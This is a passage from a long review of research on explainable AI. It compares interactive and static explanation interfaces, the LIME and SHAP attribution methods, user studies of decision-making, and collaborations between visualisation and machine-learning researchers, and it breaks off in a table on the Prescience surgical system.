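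In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's own explanations of its earlier answers. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could easily be chance with 700 questions. This pattern resembles the one in the loan experiment, where people with explanations found the AI more predictable and became worse at catching its mistakes. However, the explanations in this study were neither interactive nor feature attributions.

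Interactive explanations also take time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people with interactive explanations took 12 minutes and everyone else took 7, though some of the others had no explanations to read. In the loan experiment, the GPT-4 group spent 40 minutes longer than the control group, or about four more minutes per application. Some of the extra time was compulsory, because participants had to look at two or more kinds of explanation in each conversation. Still, at that rate, a loan officer who handled 20 applications a day would spend about 80 extra minutes on them for accuracy of 63 per cent instead of 62.

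### What larger reviews add

Single experiments can mislead, and two reviews reach somewhat different conclusions. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) covers 48 studies in which people used interactive explanations, and concludes that interaction improves perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI, but takes longer. The results on mental effort and overconfidence conflict. These conclusions are more favourable than the results of the large experiments described above, but the paper is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have found without combining their results into one estimate.

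Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The meta-analysis doesn't separate interactive from static explanations. People who had an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice.

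Haag also found that studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit of explanations may be smaller than the reported average. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it was feature attribution, similar examples, or the changes that would alter the prediction. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve decisions just by switching types. The choice may still matter for particular tasks, since an average over many tasks can hide differences between them.

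### Crowdworkers and professionals

Nearly all the large samples consist of people recruited online for tasks they wouldn't otherwise do. Cheng and colleagues' participants weren't admissions officers, and Liu and colleagues' weren't judges. The participants in the bicycle experiment were professionals, but they didn't work in bicycle rental. The healthcare workers who tried TalkToModel were closer to its intended users, but the figures above measure their opinions of it, not their decisions.

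One experiment with experts doing realistic work had a much better result. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared experts who saw only an AI's predictions with experts who also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one fifth of the rate without them. The heatmaps were static, so the result is evidence that explanations help, but not that interaction does.

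A likely reason for the difference is that the experts could check what they saw. A heatmap highlights a spot on an image, and someone who knows the product can judge whether anything is wrong there. A bar that attributes part of a defendant's risk to age offers nothing similar to inspect. But expertise isn't always enough. In the study of 457 clinicians that Afroogh and colleagues cite, explanations failed to reveal that a model was biased.

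None of these experiments compares interactive with static explanations among professionals doing their own jobs, which would be the most relevant test. Participants could change the case, choose between explanations or ask about them, but they could not adjust a setting such as LIME's kernel width. The experiments therefore don't test whether such a control helps people or lets them tune an explanation to their expectations.

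### Would better interaction do better?

Defenders of interactive explanations can reply that these experiments tested particular designs, some of them clumsy. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, participants either ignored the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The team then added an instructional video and reminders to use the controls, but still found no gain in accuracy in the main experiment.

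There is better support for the reply in a study of image explanations. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people with academic or research affiliations mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. Each person tried a static version and three interactive ones:

- *Filtering* hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- *Overlays* labelled a part of the bird, or showed where it was, when the user pointed at the explanation.
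- *Counterfactuals* let the user change up to six features, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

Participants clearly preferred the overlays to the static version. Twelve of the 24 found the counterfactuals overwhelming, which isn't surprising, since six features with two options each make 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and put it back before trying the next. They were in effect running controlled experiments by hand, which the software could have done for them. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a well-chosen starting view, inputs that can be changed independently, and fewer possible results.

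But the most tiring version also helped some of the 16 participants who were confused by one kind of static explanation. Six of them worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the bars move. Overall, participants didn't rate any version as significantly better for understanding the model, and nobody had to decide whether to accept its advice. The study can therefore guide efforts to make interaction less tiring, but it doesn't show whether that leads to better judgements.

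Most interactive explanations help people see why the AI reached its answer, which may be why they end up agreeing with it. An alternative is to give people reasons to doubt the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that showed such counter-explanations only when a user's trust was high. In those cases, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8 to 20 per cent. When the assistant always showed counter-explanations, the benefits were smaller, perhaps because people stopped reading them. In one setting, people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations.

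This is the strongest evidence that design can improve how people rely on AI. The improvement depended more on the timing of the explanation than on its content. The gains were smaller across all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. A working system would also need a way to detect when a user trusts it too much.

Interfaces can also make people think before they accept advice, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises evidence that it may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. The evaluative chat in the loan experiment used this idea by confronting people with their own reasons, but its users kept barely more of their right answers than the menu-chat group did.

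Other researchers hope that people will judge better as they learn over time. Baniecki and colleagues, who argue for examining a model through a sequence of linked explanations, report a user study in which this improved people's decisions and raised their confidence. That is a good result if confidence rose most where the decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that directly test how people learn from working with an AI. Participants in the bicycle experiment beat the model after 16 rounds of feedback, whichever kind of help they had, which suggests why such tests matter.

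A defender can use this reply to excuse any failure by blaming the design. The reply becomes testable once someone states beforehand which part of a design should help and then removes that part. Kruschel and colleagues plan a study of this kind. They will vary the model's curves, the feedback and the type of help separately, and include a group with no help. If people do equally well with feedback alone, neither the explanation nor the conversation about it taught them to correct the model.

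## How can a better algorithm and a better interface be compared?

Published results offer little help to someone who must choose between improving an explanation tool's algorithm and improving its interface, because the two groups of researchers measure success differently. Algorithm designers usually report an error, as the inventors of LEMON and Leverage SHAP did. Interface designers more often ask people for their opinions. *FINCH* (2025) presents a display of how features interact and evaluates its understandability, usability and helpfulness. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested a tool that includes Kernel SHAP on 20 people, measuring its usability and their satisfaction. Other designers rely on case studies, and more than a third of the techniques in the survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues had no evaluation by users. Nobody knows how large a gain in satisfaction, or in correct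 decisions, is equivalent to a 50 per cent smaller error.

Changing the algorithm and the chart together makes it hard to tell which one helped, so researchers have good reason to change one at a time. But few then test the two together. Jesus, Bento and colleagues observed in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) that experiments with people seldom compare explanation methods and more often compare visualisations or types of output. Practitioners don't fill this gap either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, of whom 35 per cent had checked their explanations with quantitative metrics and only 12 per cent with a user study.

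### Why neither measure can replace the other

Even faithfulness can be measured in several ways, and the tests that Sarpong and Commey list are not equivalent. One test removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls. Another checks whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. For the house with a garden and a station, SHAP passes the second test and LIME fails it. But both methods give the garden the largest attribution, so they score the same on a test that removes only the top feature.

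An explanation method may score well on such tests without helping anyone. For image models, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that current faithfulness metrics poorly predict how useful an explanation is to people. A heatmap can correctly mark an animal's ear without showing what about the ear's shape matters. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that better attributions improve understanding only if the explanation reflects the model's reasoning and people can use that accuracy.

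*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where accurate numbers misled people. The researchers trained a neural network to sort Boston homes into three price classes using five features, which they labelled F1 to F5 so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Of the 46 participants, all with technical backgrounds, 24 saw LIME's explanations and 22 saw SHAP's. With only five features, Kernel SHAP can avoid sampling error. But the scale of SHAP's chart changed from one home to the next, and the chart showed long bars even when every feature contributed very little. Eight of the 22 SHAP users said the scaling had misled them and that they had needed extra time to find the real contributions. The fault was in the chart, so no test of faithfulness would have detected it.

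People read Kaur and colleagues' deliberately mislabelled charts as accurately as the real ones, so both sets of charts would have passed a comprehension quiz.

Jalali and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP directly. Their overall comprehension scores did not differ significantly. SHAP's users did better than LIME's on a home that the model classified confidently, but lost this advantage on one near the boundary between classes. Participants then predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They did this after studying three explained examples, and again after seeing explanations of further examples, including misclassified ones:

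| Correct predictions of the model's output | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| After three explained examples | 42% | 34% |
| After further examples | 65% | 52% |

Guessing would give about 33 per cent. The extra examples, which required no change to either algorithm, seem to have helped more than switching from SHAP to LIME. However, people always saw the extra examples second and were tested on the same two homes both times, so some of the improvement may be practice. The difference between the methods may also be partly due to their charts, because only LIME's chart gave a range of values for each feature, which helped people find a threshold.

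### Fraud analysts and the choice of experiment

Jesus and colleagues kept the display the same and varied only the algorithm. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases that the retailer's model was uncertain about. They first saw only the transaction, then also the model's fraud score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. Every explanation listed the six largest contributions in words, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it.

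A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts and reached a different verdict:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Dollar regret, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
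| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| The same, with random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In Jesus and colleagues' 2021 study, the score alone seemed to lower the analysts' accuracy. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the recovery was not statistically significant. LIME and SHAP performed about equally, even though their explanations were very different. Across all its explanations, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP used 89. The researchers had planned their sample to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

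Amarasinghe and colleagues made the task more realistic. In 2021 half the transactions were fraudulent, but now the share was 15 per cent, as in the retailer's actual review queue. Analysts could also pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, which added ten minutes to the recorded time. The main measure became the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}+3\,V_{\text{fraud}}}{4\,V_{\text{good}}}$$

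$V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of good orders that the analysts blocked, $V_{\text{fraud}}$ is the total value of frauds they approved, and $V_{\text{good}}$ is the total value of all good orders. The 4 represents the value of each sale plus future purchases worth three times as much. Approving a $100 fraud therefore costs $300, while blocking a good $100 order costs $80.

No explanation reduced regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The choice of measure matters, because LIME's group had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, though its regret was not significantly higher than the others'. Someone who approved every order would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than any group. But if frauds and good orders have the same average value, that person's regret would be about 13 per cent, worse than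 any group's.

Neither the analysts' confidence nor their opinion of the explanations was a guide to how well they decided. The last two rows of the table are placebos, which used the same display but listed features that were chosen at random or irrelevant, such as the last two digits of an internet address. With these, the analysts felt less confident and rated the information much lower, yet their decisions were about as good as with LIME or SHAP. With LIME, they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

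The study had only three analysts, and they saw the placebos last, when they may already have learned to ignore explanations. It also barely changed the interface. In interviews afterwards, analysts asked for all the important information in one window, to avoid scrolling, and for a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. Nobody tested these changes, so the disappointing result applies only to LIME and SHAP in this display.

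### Has anyone varied both?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured people's decisions with an improved version of LIME or SHAP, with an improved interface, and with both together, though a few come close.

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) varied both the attribution method and the way a language model put the result into words. The study generated 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Average quality scores out of 5 were 4.28 with SHAP, 4.28 with LIME and 4.24 with neither. The choice of language model made far more difference, but this is weak evidence that presentation matters more than the algorithm, because the judges were also language models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the explanations that scored best. The judges also gave an accuracy score of 4.49 to explanations written without attributions,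 although accuracy was supposed to measure agreement with the attributions. These scores are a poor substitute for testing whether a homeowner understands the forecast.

*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) compared groups of people who saw LIME, SHAP and other explanations, but varied the format for only one method, whose explanations were shown as text, as an image or as both. The bird study by Panigrahi and colleagues combined three types of explanation with four presentations but didn't measure people's decisions.

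### How much could an explanation add?

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can compare a better algorithm with a better interface by measuring how much each improves people's decisions. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do without a chart and with one, which gives the bottom and top of the scale.

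In their example, someone decides each night whether to salt a car park. Salting costs 10 points if it doesn't freeze, and failing to salt costs 100 if it does. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, equally often. The chance of frost is then 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9 per cent. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best score without the chart. The average chance of frost is 7.96 per cent, so never salting loses 7.96 points a night, which is better than always salting.
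2. Find the best score with the chart. An ideal reader salts only when the standard deviation is 4 or 5, and loses 5.69 points.
3. Subtract. The difference is the most that any chart of this forecast can add:

$$\Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing=-5.69-(-7.96)=2.27$$

A chart that shows only the expected temperature adds nothing, however well someone draws it, because that temperature is the same every night.

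The method can also separate two kinds of human error. Suppose someone reads the chart perfectly but gets the rule backwards, salting on the safest nights and not on the riskiest. This person loses 11.5 points a night, more than someone who never looks at the chart. A better chart wouldn't help, because their choices already separate risky nights from safe ones perfectly. Wu and colleagues call this an optimisation loss. When people can't tell the nights apart, they call it a belief loss, and a better chart might reduce it.

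Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extended the method to explanations. They started from an awkward fact. The software calculates an explanation from the case's features and the model's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both would learn nothing new from it. Explanations can help only because real people don't make full use of what is in front of them. Guo and colleagues therefore compute three quantities:

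$$R_X-R_\varnothing,\qquad R_X-R_{A^H},\qquad B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$$

The ideal score is $R_X$ for someone who knows the case's features and $R_\varnothing$ for someone who knows only how common each outcome is. The difference, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, is the most an explanation could add. $R_{A^H}$ is the ideal score for someone who sees only the decisions people make without the explanation, so $R_X-R_{A^H}$ is the most an explanation could add beyond the information people already use. A third quantity is the improvement found in an experiment.

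For a given decision, $R_X-R_\varnothing$ is the same for LIME, SHAP and LEMON and for any interface, so a team could use it as a common scale to compare every combination of algorithm and interface.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. LIME's algorithm may therefore account for only a small part of the gain. In another experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Most of them added almost nothing to what people's own judgements already captured. The researchers could have learned this beforehand from a pilot study without explanations.

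The ideal scores are estimates. For text and images, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, because otherwise the ideal decision-maker could memorise the data and appear perfect. The limit also assumes the model stays the same. If people have to judge many models, an explanation can give them information about each model that the case's features do not contain.

### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the ideal decision-maker with a machine-learning model trained to do the participant's task. They record exactly what a participant would see in each case, along with the right answer, then train this simulated user on some of the records and test it on the rest. If it does much better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for the task.

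They compared simulated users with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each type of explanation. In one task, users judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased, and each case could involve a different model. In the other, users judged whether missing ages had been filled in with the average, the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted.

| Information shown | Effect of an increase: simulated | Effect of an increase: people | Planted fault: simulated | Planted fault: people |
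|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Both simulated users and people did better with LIME on one task and with SHAP on the other. LIME's explanations contained nearly everything needed to answer the question about an increase, yet people got only 69 per cent right, so a better display or better training could help. For SHAP on the same question, a new display would probably achieve little, since even the simulated user did barely better than with no explanation.

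In the other task, SHAP's usefulness depended on how many explanations the simulated user saw at once. It detected the fault 63 per cent of the time with one explanation, 84 per cent with 10, and almost always with 100. SHAP supplied the information, but no person could read hundreds of separate bar charts, so Chen and colleagues showed participants scatter plots that combined 1,000 explanations.

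In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), Martin, Chen and colleagues ran simulated users on the fraud analysts' transactions and also found no significant difference between LIME, SHAP, TreeInterpreter and the fraud score alone. Running the simulation first might have saved the analysts' time, but the matching results are weak evidence for simulation, because two studies with small samples can easily both miss a difference. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the raw fraud score did.

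A simulated user receives numbers instead of a chart, so a changing scale can't mislead it. Chen and colleagues say that visual presentation is outside the method's scope. Simulation is therefore useful for choosing which algorithms to test, but experiments on interfaces still require people.

### An invented two-by-two experiment

The following figures are invented. Suppose a team randomly assigns people to four groups and measures how many of their decisions are correct:

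| | Fixed chart | Interactive view |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 60% | 61% |
| LEMON | 62% | 72% |

With $a=1$ for LEMON and $b=1$ for the interactive view, and 0 otherwise, accuracy in percentage points is

$$60+2a+b+9ab$$

LEMON alone adds 2 points, and the interactive view alone adds 1. If the effects simply added up, the two together would reach 63 per cent. They reach 72, so 9 of the 12 points gained appear only when people have both.

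LEMON's smaller errors could help people more with an interactive view than with a fixed chart if the view let them check an explanation by changing the case. LIME's attributions would often fail this check and confuse people, while LEMON's would usually pass. People couldn't run the check with a fixed chart, so they would gain little from the smaller errors.

Suppose visualisation researchers add the interactive view to standard LIME and find a gain of 1 point, while machine-learning researchers separately put LEMON's numbers in the standard chart and find a gain of 2. Both teams would probably report no significant difference. An experiment needs about 9,300 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting LEMON's 2-point gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the interactive view's 1-point gain requires about 37,000 per group. Detecting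 the joint effect of 9 points requires only about 890 in each of the four groups, although more are needed if each person makes many decisions.

Averages can mislead here too. LEMON's advantage is 6.5 points averaged over both displays, and the interactive view's is 5.5 points averaged over both algorithms. Someone who read only these averages might adopt only one improvement and gain less than they expected.

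The benchmark shows whether 12 points is a lot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone who always gave the most common answer would be right 55 per cent of the time and an ideal decision-maker 80 per cent. LIME with a fixed chart then achieves 5 of the 25 available points, and LEMON with the interactive view achieves 17.

In a real experiment, a better algorithm and a better interface might instead solve the same problem, so that either one alone raised accuracy to 70 per cent and the two together raised it only to 71. The experiment would also need a group that saw only the model's predictions and another that explored random attributions in the interactive view. If random attributions also brought people close to 72 per cent, the improvement would come mostly from the extra time and attention they gave each case rather than from LEMON.

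## Where have visualisation and machine-learning researchers worked together?

The two-by-two experiment would need a team with people who can change the algorithm and people who can redesign the interface. Such teams already exist, but most have worked on approaches related to LIME and SHAP, such as image heatmaps or models simple enough to read. They differ in what they changed and how thoroughly they tested it.

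### Google's heatmaps, and what people saw in them

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg were well known for data visualisation before they turned to machine learning at Google. They worked there with machine-learning researchers such as Been Kim, developing algorithms as well as interfaces.

One of the algorithms improves *sensitivity maps*, a form of feature attribution for images. A sensitivity map colours each pixel by how fast the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. The maps are often speckled with pixels that look random. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the score fluctuates with tiny changes in pixel values, so its slope at a single point would mean little.

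Suppose a score equals $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1, because the ripple never exceeds 0.01. But the exact slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over many nearby points brings it back to about 1. SmoothGrad does the same with images by making $n$ copies, adding random noise to each and averaging their maps:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

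Smilkov and colleagues got the best results when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

They also gave advice on display, because the choice of colours mattered more than they had expected. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. They warned against the common practice of multiplying the map by the image. This makes the picture sharper, but if black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background always stays dark, however much the network depends on it.

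Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or a rival method, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This standard is risky because a correct map sometimes highlights the background, as it would for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. *SmoothGrad* does acknowledge that the speckles might accurately reflect what the network is doing. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later traced some of the remaining noise to SmoothGrad's own sampling, which can push values outside the permitted range.

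A few months later, Kim, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues ran a much better test in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some training sets the captions were always right, and in others some or all of them were random words. The team then removed the captions and checked whether accuracy fell, which showed whether a network relied on the picture or the caption.

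Fifty people recruited on Mechanical Turk looked at sensitivity maps, some made with SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led people to the right answer, the other did not.

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that explains a network by concepts instead of pixels. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, an analyst takes these steps:

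1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Feed both sets to the network and record the activity in one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction at right angles to the dividing line, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the *concept activation vector*, $v$.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the layer's activity moves in that direction.

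The result, called the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\bigl|\{x:\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v>0\}\bigr|}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ turns it into the zebra score. Any set of pictures yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so the team repeated the procedure, typically with 500 different random sets, and kept only concepts whose scores consistently differed from 0.5.

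In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what each network relied on. The experiment shows that heatmaps failed people, but it didn't test whether TCAV helps them, because the 50 participants never saw its scores. The score also counts only whether each slope is positive, so a slope of 0.001 weighs as much as a slope of 5. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), this all-or-nothing counting can make the scores vary widely.

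Even so, the sequence is a good argument for mixed teams. Several of the people who had made heatmaps clearer later tested whether heatmaps gave people accurate information, and published discouraging results.

### Fifteen months with an interface

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, describes an interface that leaves the algorithm unchanged and treats any model as a black box. Users can edit a case and rerun the model, plot how the prediction changes with one feature, or find the most similar case that got a different decision. To measure similarity, the tool adds up the differences between two cases, dividing each numeric difference by the feature's standard deviation so that salaries in thousands don't outweigh ages in tens.

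The team revised the tool over 15 months. Four teams and eight individuals inside the company tried a prototype on their own models, and those who got it working used it in their daily jobs for two to three weeks. Two workshops followed, one with five novices and one with more than 70 people at Harvard.

Originally, moving the slider for the decision threshold rearranged all the data points on the screen at once, the kind of tight link interface designers usually recommend. Users found the constant movement confusing and asked for less interactivity there, so the team replaced the points with simple tables of errors and a curve.

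The best evidence for the tool is that it helped engineers find real bugs. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that the curve for one feature was flat for every case, though the feature should have mattered a lot. A fault in the code was keeping the feature from reaching the model in live use. An engineer compared two models that predict a health measurement and found that the code for the older one had swapped the first and last readings. The usual error metrics had looked reasonable because the model was accurate on the swapped data.

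These findings are much more solid than an expert's opinion that a tool is helpful, because an engineer can confirm a bug by reading the code. But they don't show that the What-If Tool was necessary. Interventional SHAP would have given the missing feature a value of exactly zero in every case, and an attentive reader of a bar chart might have noticed that.

### Models that people can edit or choose

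Researchers at Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech instead built interfaces for models that people can interpret without LIME or SHAP. Gamut (2019), by Hohman, Caruana and colleagues, lets data scientists explore a generalised additive model, the type that Kaur and colleagues compared with SHAP. Hohman and colleagues designed it to study how professionals interpret models. A later system, GAM Changer, also lets people edit the model.

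Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer as a collaboration between researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction, physicians and data scientists. They came from Georgia Tech, the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and NYU Langone Health, a hospital group. The models it edits have the form

$$g(y)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_j(x_j)$$

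where $y$ is the predicted outcome, $g$ converts it to a suitable scale, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve for one of the $k$ features. The user selects part of a curve and drags it, smooths it, flattens it or forces it to rise steadily. For the last of these, the software finds the rising curve that departs least from the original. After each edit it recalculates the model's accuracy, and it shows which groups of people the edit affects. It also records every change so that a colleague can review or undo it.

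One model for predicting death from pneumonia gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, probably because doctors treat them sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send those patients home, so the team removed asthma's effect. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as patients 30 years younger, so the team raised the older patients' predicted risk to match that of slightly younger people. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this changed only two classifications, both from right to wrong, but the software also showed that women were over-represented among the patients affected.

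GAM Changer avoids a problem with adjustable explanations such as LIME's. Someone who changes LIME's kernel width until fever looks harmful changes the explanation but not the model. In an additive model, the curves are the model. On the scale of $g$, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the feature's value minus the curve's average height. Moving the curve therefore changes the predictions and the explanation together, so the explanation stays faithful.

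The user may make the model worse. Accuracy figures offer limited protection against this. The asthma pattern was accurate for past patients, so removing it could look like a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that such judgements varied among seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with credit. Two of those five still raised the scores, one because the model should not "punish people with no debt". Another participant was unwilling to raise them without asking a finance expert.

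All seven participants gave GAM Changer the top rating for enjoyment, but they were probably keen already, since they had answered an advertisement on the discussion board of a software library for generalised additive models. The medical examples are better evidence of use. A physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, and the team reported that a large hospital would adapt it. Wang and colleagues have also built GAM Changer into InterpretML, a widely used software package, so data scientists can open it where they already work.

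Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University developed a way to generate every simple decision tree whose error is close to the lowest possible. Choosing among the thousands of nearly equally good trees it can produce is difficult, and a ranked list would hide what they have in common. Visualisation researchers at Georgia Tech therefore joined the Duke group and colleagues at Fujitsu and the University of British Columbia to build an interface, *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). It displays the trees as a set of concentric rings. The inner ring shows the first question in each tree, the next ring shows the question that follows, and the width of a segment shows how many trees share that sequence of questions.

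For the COMPAS data on reoffending, the algorithm produced 1,365 trees. All of them use the number of previous crimes, and more than half start with it. Only 33 use neither age nor sex. A court that objects to those features could choose one of the 33 and lose little accuracy. This option would be hard to discover from a single model and its SHAP values. Leaving out a feature doesn't guarantee fairness, however, since the number of previous crimes may be related to age.

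TimberTrek responds directly to Rudin's complaint that toolkits offer few useful interfaces for readable models. The evidence for it is the weakest of these cases, because *TimberTrek* presents only two hypothetical scenarios and no tests with real users.

### Surrogate rules at a bank

Capital One, an American bank, worked with visualisation researchers at New York University on a method closer to LIME. Like LIME, it uses a surrogate, but one that describes the whole model rather than the model's behaviour around one case. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) published the new algorithm and display together in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*.

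The algorithm produces if-then rules, and the user sets how faithful each rule must be, how many cases it must cover, how long it may be, and how finely it may divide each feature. Suppose a rule reads "if income is below 30,000 and the applicant has debts, the model refuses". If 200 of 1,000 applicants meet both conditions and the model refuses 190 of them, the rule covers 20 per cent of the cases and is 95 per cent faithful. More faithful rules are usually longer or cover fewer cases, so the user has to decide which requirements matter most.

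A plain list of rules makes it hard to see which ones share a condition. The display therefore arranges the rules as a tree and keeps every condition on the same feature in the same column. This layout needs rules that form a hierarchy, which the algorithm was designed to produce, and the algorithm would make little sense without the display.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the parts separately. Their algorithm beat surrogate decision trees in many respects, and 24 volunteers used the display to perform fairly difficult tasks with very high accuracy. They then watched seven experts from a private bank explore financial data with the whole system. These tests are the most complete among these projects, but the observation of experts had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have found as much with another tool.

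### SHAP in the operating theatre

SHAP's designers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, worked with anaesthetists in Seattle on Prescience, a system that predicts *hypoxaemia*, a dangerous fall in a patient's blood oxygen, during surgery. According to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), Lee and Jerry Kim, a doctor at Seattle Children's, conceived the project. None of the team's eleven members listed a visualisation group as their affiliation.

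Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, trained the model on records of about 50,000 operations and developed both a faster way to calculate attributions and a display for them. In one example the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the usual odds, and the screen breaks this down as

$$0.75\times1.4\times1.9\times1.2\approx2.4$$

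for a normal pulse, shallow breathing, a high body mass index and everything else. Attributions that add up in log-odds become factors that multiply when expressed as odds, and a doctor can make sense of "1.9 times" much more easily than of a log-odds value of 0.64. A longer version is an early form of SHAP's force plot. Turning such plots upright and placing one beside another for each moment of the operation shows when the risk rose and why.

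The force plot did worst in the house-price experiment on SHAP's charts. It may be more useful to anaesthetists than to those participants, since anaesthetists need to see which factor has just changed and whether they can do something about it. But Lundberg and colleagues didn't compare the force plot with any other chart.

Five practising anaesthetists judged replays of recorded operations, with Prescience's help on half the cases and without it on the other half. The table shows the chance that a case which led to hypoxaemia got a higher risk rating than one which didn't, where 0.5 is guesswork:

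| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
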